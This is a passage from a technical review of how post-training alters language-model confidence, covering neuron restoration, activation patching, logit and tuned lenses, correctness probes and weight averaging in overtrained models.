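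Other questions can help distinguish scaling from addition. The table shows the probability of answer A for three base margins, assuming the neurons always add the same amount.

| Base margin | Base model | Margin × 1.5 | Margin + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

On the last question, scaling increases the model's confidence in B, while addition makes it switch to A. But outputs alone can't distinguish one neuron that adds 1 from a thousand that each add 0.001, so researchers have to intervene inside the network to tell which is present.

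A change can also be spread over many neurons and still be simple. If the thousand neurons all write along the same few directions in the residual stream, and those directions account for the change on most questions, the change is distributed but low-dimensional. No small set of neurons could undo it, but removing those few directions would. (For a single question this is trivial, because only δ·x and s matter there.)

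*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined accuracy by comparing a base model's activations at layer 18 with those of its fine-tuned version and finding the directions in which they differed most. Copying the fine-tuned model's values along just 16 of these directions into the base model brought it to about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. That figure includes what the base model could already do, so the share of the improvement recovered is somewhat lower. Copying the values in a plane linked to periodic patterns in the activations raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, so the choice of directions matters a great deal.

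### Predictions for each test

| Test | Localised | Distributed, low-dimensional | Fully distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore neurons to base values, most important first | Most of the entropy returns after a few neurons | Entropy returns slowly over many neurons, but a few directions restore most of it | Entropy returns slowly for neurons and directions alike |
| Restore random sets of the same size | Almost nothing returns | A little returns, and more for larger sets | Nearly as much returns as for the chosen sets |
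| Interpolate the weights towards the base | Moving a few neurons' weights has most of the effect, unless the cause lies in earlier layers | Each block of weights has part of the effect, and the parts roughly add up | Each block has a small effect, and the parts may not add up |
| Patch activations between the models | A few neurons carry the change across | A few directions carry it, from some depth onwards | Only the whole residual stream carries it |
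| Fit one temperature | Works if the neurons act through normalisation, by a similar factor on every question | Works if the directions do the same | Can fit the average, but probably not every question |

The predictions in this table are all deductions, and researchers have tested most of them only on behaviours other than calibration. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) restored neurons in order of importance to see how much of a model's safety training came back. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) exchanged activations between base and post-trained models and measured which tokens the models preferred. On confidence itself, several groups have fitted temperatures, and *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reset neurons and interpolated weights in a deliberately overtrained model. None of these experiments traced how entropy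 returns as the number of restored neurons grows from one to thousands in an ordinary pair of base and post-trained models.

The temperature test is the least decisive because one temperature can fit the average under all three explanations. A poor fit is more informative because it rules out a uniform change in the gain. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect a poor fit. The researchers split the training data by reward and ran one pass of reinforcement learning on each half. Entropy at the first generated token ended up much lower for the high-reward group, and they concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't sharpen all predictions equally. But high-reward prompts may be easier, in which case their entropy might have been lower from the start.

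### Restoring neurons to their base values

A restoration curve shows how much of the lost entropy comes back as researchers restore more neurons in the post-trained model. With k neurons restored, the share is

$$R(k) = \frac{H_k - H_{post}}{H_{base} - H_{post}}$$

where each H is an average entropy over the same text. A localised change gives a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. In the example with 1,000 small contributions, the curve climbs all the way to the thousandth neuron.

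Even then, entropy doesn't recover in a straight line. Restoring half of the thousand neurons brings the margin halfway back, from 3 to 2.5, but restores only 45% of the lost entropy between the two tokens. Plotting margins as well as entropy would keep readers from mistaking this curvature for an interaction between neurons.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is a good template. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with SFT and then with DPO on harmlessness data. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two stages on the same text, then copied the DPO model's activations into the SFT model, starting with the neurons that differed most. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6% of the total, restored over 90% of the safety score. Copying those of random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect.

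The comparison with random sets matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, patching enough neurons always works. How much a random set should restore depends on how widely the change is spread. If the thousand neurons in the example were among the 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B's last layer, a random set of 1,000 would include about 70 of those thousand and lower the margin by 0.07. If every neuron in the layer contributed equally, random sets would restore as much as chosen sets of the same size.

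It's harder to say whether 20,000 neurons count as localised. They are a small share of the network, but 2,000 times as many as the ten entropy neurons in the usual comparison. The training method also favoured a neuron-level result. It could only multiply each MLP activation by a learned factor, so every difference between the SFT and DPO models had to enter through MLP neurons. Ordinary post-training changes attention weights too, so changing neurons might not restore confidence as cleanly.

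The effect of patching also depends on the starting model. On one set of harmful prompts, patching these neurons moved the Llama 2 SFT model's harm score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly past the DPO model's −11.8. In the base model, the same patch moved the score from 2.2 to −7.2, 67% of the way to the DPO model's score. Neurons that account for the effect of DPO may not account for that of SFT, and the same could easily be true of confidence neurons.

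*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses a stricter comparison. The researchers drew 300 control neurons from outside the candidate set, spread across layers in the same proportions as the candidates, and accepted a candidate only if its effect stood out from the controls' effects. In tests of confidence neurons, the controls should also write vectors of similar length to the candidates', since any neuron can change the divisor used in normalisation.

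The ranking method can decide the outcome before the test begins. Liu and colleagues looked for the neurons that contributed most to an overconfident model's chosen tokens. They ran the overtrained model and its base on the same responses and picked the positions where entropy differed most. For neurons that write directly to the residual stream, they scored each one by

$$\text{score}_i = a_i\,\bigl(w_i\cdot(\gamma\odot u)\bigr)/s$$

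where $a_i$ is the activation, $w_i$ holds the output weights, u is the chosen token's unembedding row, and s stays fixed at its value from the normal run. Holding s fixed gives entropy neurons a score near zero, because they hardly affect any logit directly. The method would therefore tend to pass over the neurons that best fit a localised explanation.

Interpolation moves the weights along a straight line between the two models:

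$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_{post} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{base}$$

If each weight change has a small, independent effect, the margin rises steadily with α, whether the changes are in ten neurons or all of them. A smooth curve for the whole model therefore can't distinguish localised from distributed change, but its shape can reveal interactions. If post-training changes one layer to write a signal and a later layer to read it, the effect depends on the product of the two changes, so only a quarter of it would be present halfway through the interpolation. To locate the changes, researchers have to interpolate one set of weights at a time while holding the rest fixed.

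### Exchanging activations between the models

Patching the whole residual stream after the last layer always transfers the calibration change, except for any part caused by changes to the final normalisation gain or the unembedding matrix. Patching experiments are more useful when they find the earliest depth at which the change transfers and how few neurons, directions or positions must be patched.

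Zhou used a design with four combinations. He fed the residual stream from either the base or the post-trained model's early layers into either model's late layers. He let both models continue the same prompt until their top tokens differed, then measured the margin of the post-trained model's token over the base model's. If $\Delta_B$ is the effect of switching to the post-trained late layers after base early layers, and $\Delta_D$ is the effect of the same switch after post-trained early layers, the interaction is

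$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

A value of C near zero means that the late layers' change works about equally well after base or post-trained early layers. Across five base and instruction-tuned pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, switching to the post-trained late layers added 0.76 logits after base early layers and 2.44 after post-trained ones, so C was 1.68. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths, the late layers added 3.43 logits on maths prompts after base early layers and 3.28 after its own, so C was near zero.

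In the Allen Institute's versions of Llama 3.1 8B, C was 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after reinforcement learning. C rose most during DPO, which is also when Luo and colleagues measured a rise in calibration error in this family. Three checkpoints are too few to establish a connection, and calibration error barely changed during reinforcement learning even though C rose again.

In a controlled experiment, Zhou fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same responses in four formats, using ordinary instructions for one copy and made-up codes for the other. The codes raised C by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, so training on the same responses can distribute computation across layers quite differently depending on the prompts.

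Applying this to confidence can mislead, because a pure change of scale also produces an interaction. Suppose both models prefer the same answer, with a margin of 2 from the base early layers and 4 from the post-trained ones. Late layers that multiply every margin by 1.5 would turn these into 3 and 6. The gains are 1 and 2, so C is 1, even though the late layers do the same thing to both inputs. Ratios of margins would reveal this, since both are 1.5.

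Scaling can't explain all of Zhou's results. He measured positions where the base model and the post-trained model preferred different tokens. Scaling up the base model's margin there would have moved it further from the post-trained model's choice, but the average effect was to move it closer. These positions also exclude the cases that matter most for calibration, where the two models agree on the answer and differ only in confidence.

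Mixed models can also behave unlike either of the models they combine. Laubrock patched activations from an Apertus SFT model into its base model at layer 12, at the positions after the text. The base model's sensitivity fell from +0.43 to −0.48, below the SFT model's −0.04. That drop of 0.91 is 194% of the 0.47 difference between the two models. A share above 100%, or one that varies erratically from layer to layer, suggests that the models are not very compatible.

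*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for the disruption caused by mixing two models. The researchers patched activations between two checkpoints on arithmetic problems, once from a problem with the opposite carry and once from the same problem, then subtracted the second effect from the first. Their exploratory test on 15 pairs of problems gave no support for an easily isolated carry signal. Confidence has no equivalent of the opposite-carry problem, but researchers could patch between two post-trained checkpoints with equal confidence. If entropy changed anyway, mixing the models would probably be the cause.

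### Self-repair

Restoring or removing a component also changes the input to later components, and some of them may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another often compensated for part of the effect, and that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the most likely token. If an intervention makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its probability less, which would hide part of the intervention's effect on confidence.

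Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.3. They attribute part of it, possibly 30%, to normalisation. With all other components held fixed, the change in the logit is

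$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, and S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. In one head of Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, replacing the head's output with its average made the divisor smaller 98.75% of the time.

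A margin is much less sensitive to this kind of repair. When S/S′ is 1.02, a margin of 2 grows by only 0.04. Every other positive margin at that position also grows, so ablating a neuron with no special role in confidence can make a model slightly more confident just by shortening the residual vector.

Rushing and Nanda described self-repair as noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57% of the margin between the answers. Some later neurons pushed against the verdict in normal operation, and pushed less as the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal. A later neuron's contribution followed a straight line:

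$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + g\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 when the main signal is normal, 0 when it doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. They call a direction with a negative slope g a counterweight. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a positive slope, reinforcing the signal. The ratio depends on how they chose the directions, all of which promote or suppress words for true and false.

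On this account, the compensation is present before ablation, and ablation only reveals it. The base models responded the same way, so post-training didn't create it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. But Ahmad and colleagues studied different components and a different task, and they measured a margin instead of a single logit, which by itself makes normalisation look less important.

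If other parts of the model partly cancelled a neuron's effect, they would distort its restoration curve. Suppose post-training made a neuron add 1 more to the margin, and the other parts cancelled 0.3 of that. Restoring the neuron would then lower the margin by only 0.7. Researchers who expected the direct contributions to match the total effect might look for the missing 0.3 in other neurons. Restoring the neuron partway, in several steps, would help to reveal a steady opposing response.

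Self-repair is less of a problem for entropy neurons, because they are in the last layer and only the normalisation comes after them. For earlier neurons, one remedy is to repeat the whole search after the first round, as the study of image and text models did, to find backup neurons that the first set might have hidden.

### Shared neurons, combined effects and narrow pathways

Patching neurons can raise a model's entropy simply because the patch damages the model and makes it less sure. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so restoring one to correct the model's confidence may disturb something else. Chen and colleagues found that many of the same neurons mattered for safety and for helpfulness but needed different activations for each, and that setting these neurons to the values that suited helpfulness made the models less safe. Besides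 raising entropy, a successful patch should move the model's predictions closer to the base model's, token by token, and shouldn't make it less accurate than both the base and post-trained models.

The effect of disabling several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues disabled two more attention heads besides the one that drives entropy neuron 11.2378 on repeated text. Disabling either of the two alone made little difference to the neuron, but disabling both along with the first head brought its activation down almost to its level before the repetition. Testing heads one at a time would not have revealed their role. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar effect in the models with two main neurons, where slightly weakening both moved the later neurons by more than the sum of the separate effects. The order in which researchers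 restore neurons can therefore change the curve, and averaging over several orders would make it more reliable.

Finally, a few neurons may carry a change that post-training made elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can look critical in activation patching simply because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues therefore copied weights as well as activations from a post-trained model into its base model, and measured how much this restored an internal signal for following instructions.

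The weights that did most to create this signal were in shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered the signal, and later components turned it into output. The experiment tested instruction following. For individual neurons, Sun and colleagues mostly used a gradient approximation, because copying each neuron's weights in turn would have taken too much computation.

The same comparison applies to the entropy neuron that becomes half as active after post-training. Restoring its activation would bring back all the lost entropy, but restoring its weights would bring back none. The change in confidence would be localised, because restoring one neuron's activation could undo it, even if the weight changes that caused it were spread across every earlier layer.

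## How confidence forms across layers and along directions

A change in confidence can enter the network at one depth and reach the output through later layers, so researchers need a way to see how sure a model is partway through. The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer ℓ:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

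The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2. By the middle layers, the lens usually showed a plausible prediction of the next token, which later layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one of the early predictions was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive".

The post gives two reasons why this works. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Training also penalises the sum of squared weights, which favours many small steps over one large one. A change of 1 incurs a penalty of 1 if a single layer makes it, but only 0.1 if ten layers each contribute 0.1. This is a reason to expect distributed computation in general, although training sometimes produces large weights despite the penalty, as in entropy neurons.

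### Weaknesses of the logit lens

The logit lens treats all the remaining layers as if they added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the average output of later layers may be far from zero, and that the same information can be represented differently at different depths. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

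Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the residual stream through a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's own final distribution greatly reduces the bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text it was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Researchers could therefore use the same lens to read a base model and its post-trained version.

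The tuned lens has a drawback for studying calibration, though, because it is trained to match the final output. If the late layers adjust confidence in the same way on every question, the lens learns that adjustment and applies it at earlier layers, before the model has made it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that swapping one lens for the other made little difference in a small check on 100 yes-or-no prompts, but that check was not about calibration.

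### The confidence correction phase

Joshi and colleagues applied the logit lens to Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, mainly on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After each layer, they measured accuracy, ECE and maximum calibration error (MCE), the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

On the humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of random guessing, until layer 22, then rose and settled around layer 26. ECE rose over layers 25 to 28 and fell from layer 28 to layer 31, the last layer, while accuracy hardly changed. Plots of accuracy against confidence showed that the model was overconfident before the fall. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a confidence correction phase and found one in all four models on MMLU. The table gives layer numbers, counting from 0.

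| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy settles | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (humanities) | 22 | 26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |

Llama 3 8B shows most clearly that confidence can change after accuracy has settled, because its accuracy levels off eight layers before its expected calibration error (ECE) starts to rise. This pattern is harder to find on other tasks. Phi-2's accuracy on grammar, cause-and-effect and film-review tasks kept rising until about layer 28, so its calibration could have improved just because its answers did.

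The apparent correction could be a constant adjustment that doesn't depend on the model detecting its overconfidence. Suppose that at layer 28 the normalisation divisor is 10 and the logit lens shows a margin of 3 between two answers, which gives a confidence of 0.95. The last three layers then add the same vector in the null space of the unembedding matrix on every question, raising the divisor to 15. The margin falls to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, which would look like overconfidence followed by correction in the logit lens. A tuned lens could learn to add the same vector, in which case it would show 0.88 from layer 28 onwards.

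Reading layer 28 with the logit lens is equivalent to deleting layers 29 to 31 and running the rest of the model. The correction phase therefore supports the causal claim that Phi-2 would be more overconfident without its last three layers. But this ablation replaces the contributions of three whole layers with zero, and results for entropy neurons have shown how much the choice of replacement value can matter.

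*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) applied the tuned lens to five models. Confidence in the eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it ended up somewhat lower for wrong answers. The correlation between settling on an answer at a later layer and being wrong was mostly weak, ranging from −0.17 to 0.48, but it was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test set.

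Kim and colleagues included Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version among their models. Averaged over the 17 test sets, the correlation between difficulty and the depth at which the model commits was 0.26 in the base model and 0.23 in the instruction-tuned one, so post-training seems to have changed it little. They did not measure ECE, so their results don't show whether post-training altered the correction phase.

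### The correction phase after post-training

Joshi and colleagues name their models without "Instruct" or "Chat", which suggests they used base versions, and they don't compare any base model with its post-trained counterpart. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) later studied only post-trained models in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether news articles were real or fake, and found a correction phase in every model on all three datasets.

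If Joshi and colleagues used base versions, the phase exists in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both before and after post-training. Post-training could still have weakened it, but we can't tell by comparing the two studies' numbers because they used different tasks.

Singh and colleagues then tested articles that an earlier team had rewritten to mislead detectors, with fake news in the style of CNN or The New York Times and real news in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. In separate tests of tone, sensational and emotional rewrites raised ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral and objective ones changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10.

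Singh and colleagues conclude that the rewriting breaks the models' self-correction. Their results for Llama fit a simpler explanation, that the last layers lower confidence by a similar amount whether or not the answer is right. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On the original articles in the LUN dataset, Llama had an accuracy of 0.869 and an ECE of 0.016, so its average confidence was between 0.85 and 0.89. On the rewritten articles, its accuracy averaged 0.486 and its ECE 0.335, so its average confidence was at most 0.82.

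Under attack, the model was slightly less confident than before, but its accuracy had dropped by 38 points. Confidence was near 0.95 in the upper layers, so the last layers still seem to have lowered it, but this reduction did not grow to match the loss of accuracy. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that confidence takes a similar path for right and wrong answers.

### The calibration direction and the null space

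To see what produces the correction in Phi-2, Joshi and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream. They took the change made by each of the last three layers, scaled each change to length 1, and averaged them:

$$\hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{3}(c_{29}+c_{30}+c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. (An appendix instead describes using linear probes to find the direction, so it's unclear which procedure produced the results.) They then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream in the upper layers.

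ECE and MCE fell, and accuracy did not drop. The vector came from the humanities questions, but it also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. Similar attempts in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B did not reliably improve calibration, even though all three models have a correction phase.

The formula averages whatever the last three layers write and doesn't refer to calibration, so adding the resulting vector at an earlier layer gives the model their average output early. Adding any long enough vector also increases the divisor and flattens the prediction, which lowers ECE in an overconfident model. Joshi and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a random vector of the same length. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence for a more specific effect, because Phi-2 tended to be underconfident there and flattening alone should have made its calibration worse.

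Joshi and colleagues also tested the null space by rebuilding the unembedding matrix without its smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and ECE fluctuated slightly, both rising and falling in the middle layers. They conclude that the null space plays a supporting role in calibration, and they found that the calibration direction does not lie mainly within it.

Small fluctuations here are poor evidence that entropy neurons matter little, because the test does not disable their mechanism. Entropy neurons act through the normalisation step, which comes before the unembedding, so they shrink the logits just as much when the unembedding matrix maps the null space to zero. To disable the mechanism, researchers would have to remove the null-space part of the vector before normalisation, or hold the divisor fixed as Stolfo and colleagues did.

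### Many layers or many neurons

Joshi and colleagues describe calibration as "a distributed phenomenon", meaning that several layers shape it, not only the last. Their evidence supports this, since ECE is already falling before the final layer, where the known entropy neurons sit. But the correction is confined to the last four of 32 layers, and the evidence gives little indication of how many neurons are involved. In Llama 3 8B, those four layers contain about 57,000 MLP neurons. The lens would show the same curve whether ten of them did all the correcting or every one contributed.

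The calibration direction is similarly ambiguous, because a handful of neurons could write most of it, or thousands could each write a little. In the second case, the mechanism would be distributed but low-dimensional. To distinguish the two, researchers could sort the neurons by their contribution along the direction, which is activation times $w_{out}\cdot\hat{c}$, and count how many make up 90% of the total. Joshi and colleagues leave the search for these components to future work.

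A layer-by-layer comparison could also show where post-training acts. Suppose the base model's margin is 3 at layer 28 and 2 at the output, and post-training raises the output margin to 3. This increase could arise in two ways.

| Model | Margin at layer 28 | Final margin | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Post-trained, correction removed | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Post-trained, earlier layers changed | 4.5 | 3 | 0.95 |

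In the last row, the late layers still divide the margin by 1.5, as in the base model. An experiment limited to entropy neurons would show them working normally and miss the cause. None of these layer-wise studies makes this comparison between the base and post-trained models, although it requires only the two models, a set of questions that both answer the same way, and the logit lens.

### Correctness probes at single layers

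A probe can also look for information that the model's output doesn't reflect. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained probes on three post-trained models: Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat. For each option j in a multiple-choice question, the probe predicts how far the model's probability is from the ideal:

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

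Here $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, the target is 0.3, and if it gives a wrong option 0.2, the target is −0.2. The probe's input is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the words of the option. Miao and colleagues then add the probe's predictions to the model's probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1.

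On MMLU, this cut Mistral's ECE from 18.5% to 3.3% and raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%. DeepSeek's ECE fell from 22.1% to 6.2%. Probes trained on two other datasets also improved accuracy on four benchmarks outside their training data.

In DeepSeek, probes worked best on layers 17 to 21, in the middle of the network, and probes on the first seven layers made accuracy worse. Combining the activations of three to five layers gave no meaningful improvement over using one. The residual stream carries information forward and later layers can hold copies of it, so this result isn't strong evidence that the information originates in one layer.

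Miao and colleagues nevertheless argue that the information is distributed across many neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Removing 300 of the learned features one at a time changed ECE by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, and steering with the best 128 features together slightly worsened both accuracy and calibration. The features are learned directions rather than neurons, and removing one may do little if others carry the same information. Simple linear probes did about as well as deep ones. A linear probe reads a single direction, so the information may be low-dimensional even if it is spread over many neurons.

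CORAL also can't locate the mechanism that sets confidence, because its target is the difference between correctness and the model's own probability. If a model gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time, a probe that learned to subtract 20 percentage points would fix the calibration error without identifying what produced the 90%. CORAL's formula also changes only the output probabilities and not the activations, although Miao and colleagues call it steering.

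### Value neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reached a very different conclusion, that fewer than 1% of the "neurons" in a layer are enough to predict whether a model will succeed. A "neuron" here is a single entry of the residual stream, not a hidden unit of an MLP. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, 1% is about 41.

Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to estimate the chance that the model would solve a problem. They updated each estimate towards the next one in the response, and the last towards the actual result. They then discarded the inputs with the smallest weights and tested the estimate made before the model had written anything. The AUROC was about as high with under 1% of the inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons.

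The table gives average AUROCs over four models and two benchmarks, one of competition maths and one of school science.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full residual stream | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

The sparse set did better than the full linear probe, but the value probe is also nonlinear, was trained with a different objective, and is scored at its best pruning level. The pruning curves are a fairer comparison, and in them a few entries do about as well as, but no better than, all of them. Question length alone also beat the full linear probe, and in the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The value neurons in the table come from layers 2 to 4, so they may partly encode simple properties of the question.

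A small number of entries doesn't imply a small number of MLP neurons either. Each entry is a running sum that every earlier attention head and neuron can add to. In Llama 3.1 8B, over 57,000 MLP neurons could have added to an entry by the end of layer 3. A probe can therefore read information from a few entries even when many neurons contributed to it.

When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of these entries to zero in a single layer of a Qwen2.5 7B model trained with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random entries left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. On two tests of factual recall, zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 changed accuracy by only +3.6 and −3.0 points.

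The entries clearly matter for solving maths problems, but Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. An intervention that breaks a model's reasoning can't show that the same entries normally determine its confidence. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the selected entries may simply have unusually large values, which could make zeroing them especially harmful.

Their study is unusual in comparing a base model with post-trained ones. They searched for value neurons in Qwen2.5 7B and in two models that other teams had derived from it with reinforcement learning. For the top 1% of entries, the Jaccard index with the base model was 0.28 for one derived model and 0.29 for the other, compared with 0.005 for random sets. An index of 0.28 means that two sets of equal size share about 44% of their members.

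The overlap shows that some of the information existed before reinforcement learning. Post-training may have replaced more than half of the value neurons, but a second search of the same model might also pick different ones, as happened with hallucination neurons. Xu and colleagues list the stability of the selection as an open problem. Without a figure for repeated searches of one model, the overlap can't show how much the training changed.

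Even a perfectly stable probe could fail to detect the change in calibration. If post-training multiplied the gain of the final normalisation by 1.5 and changed nothing else, the model would become more confident in every answer, but on the same text the residual stream and every probe's reading would be identical at every layer. Post-training might also move information about success to different entries, so that a new search selects a different set, without changing the output probabilities. Patching the value neurons from the post-trained model into the base model would test their link to confidence directly.

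## What fine-tuning changes in the weights

A confidence signal in a model's activations could come from weight changes anywhere earlier in the network. Liu and colleagues came closest to tracing an entropy change to particular weights. They made a model overconfident by fine-tuning it for far too long, then restored some of its weights to their earlier values.

### Thirty-two passes over the same examples

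The experiment used EvoLM-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters whose pre-training text did not include the test questions. It compared the model after 2 epochs (passes through the data) of SFT on 100,000 maths examples with the model after 32 epochs, which the paper calls extreme over-training. The learning rate stayed constant and the usual penalty on large weights was left out, so that the damage from over-training would show in full.

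The table includes a third checkpoint from earlier in training. The last column shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of MATH-500's 500 competition problems that the model solved when it had several attempts at each.

| Checkpoint | Training loss | Entropy per token | MATH-500 accuracy | Gain from several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 |
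| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 |

Between 2 and 32 epochs, entropy fell by 87% and accuracy rose by 0.6 points, probably because the model memorised its training examples. A training loss of 0.002 means that the model gave the next token in those examples a typical probability of 99.8%. The log loss does not discourage near-certainty on memorised text, because it is justified there. This limits the argument that SFT harms calibration less than reward training because SFT keeps the log loss. The loss favours calibration on the training data, and after 32 passes the model no longer processes those data as it would a new problem.

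Liu and colleagues did not measure ECE. The overtrained model is very probably worse calibrated, but its low entropy per token can make it look more certain of a whole answer than it is. Over a 300-token solution, 0.024 nats per token adds up to 7.2 nats, the entropy of a choice among about 1,300 equally likely solutions.

After 2 epochs of fine-tuning, the differences from the base model's weights were small and smooth. After 32, they were much larger, with sharp spikes at a small share of the parameters. Liu and colleagues found these spikes in every layer and type of weight matrix they examined.

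### Averaging the weights and resetting units

They repair the overtrained model in two steps. First, they average all its weights, including the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, with the corresponding weights of the base model. This halves every change SFT made. They then take the units that contribute most to overconfident tokens and reset them fully to their base values.

To find those units, they use the logit decomposition for anything that writes directly to the residual stream. The other weights have only an indirect effect, which they estimate by multiplying a unit's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the token's logit changes with that activation. A unit with an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of 2 scores 0.2. They select the top 1% of units at each of the positions where the overtrained model's entropy differs most from the base model's, then reset every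 unit selected at any position.

A unit here is a row or column of a weight matrix, and many units are in the attention layers. In the MLP layers, a neuron's input weights and output weights count as separate units, so the procedure can reset one set without resetting the other.

Liu and colleagues judged the repair by how much the model then learned from reinforcement learning on maths problems. The scores give equal weight to the model's average on five maths benchmarks and its average on three others.

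| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaged | – | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Averaging accounts for 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained, or about 80%. The reset adds the other 0.5, and only at some settings. A budget of 2% of units per token gave a final score of 17.3, but budgets of 0.5% and 4% gave 16.7 and 15.6, both lower than averaging alone. A small change to the averaging step had an effect of similar size: keeping 55% of the SFT change instead of 50% lowered the score by 0.4. Without a margin of error, a gain of 0.5 at the best of four budgets could easily be noise.

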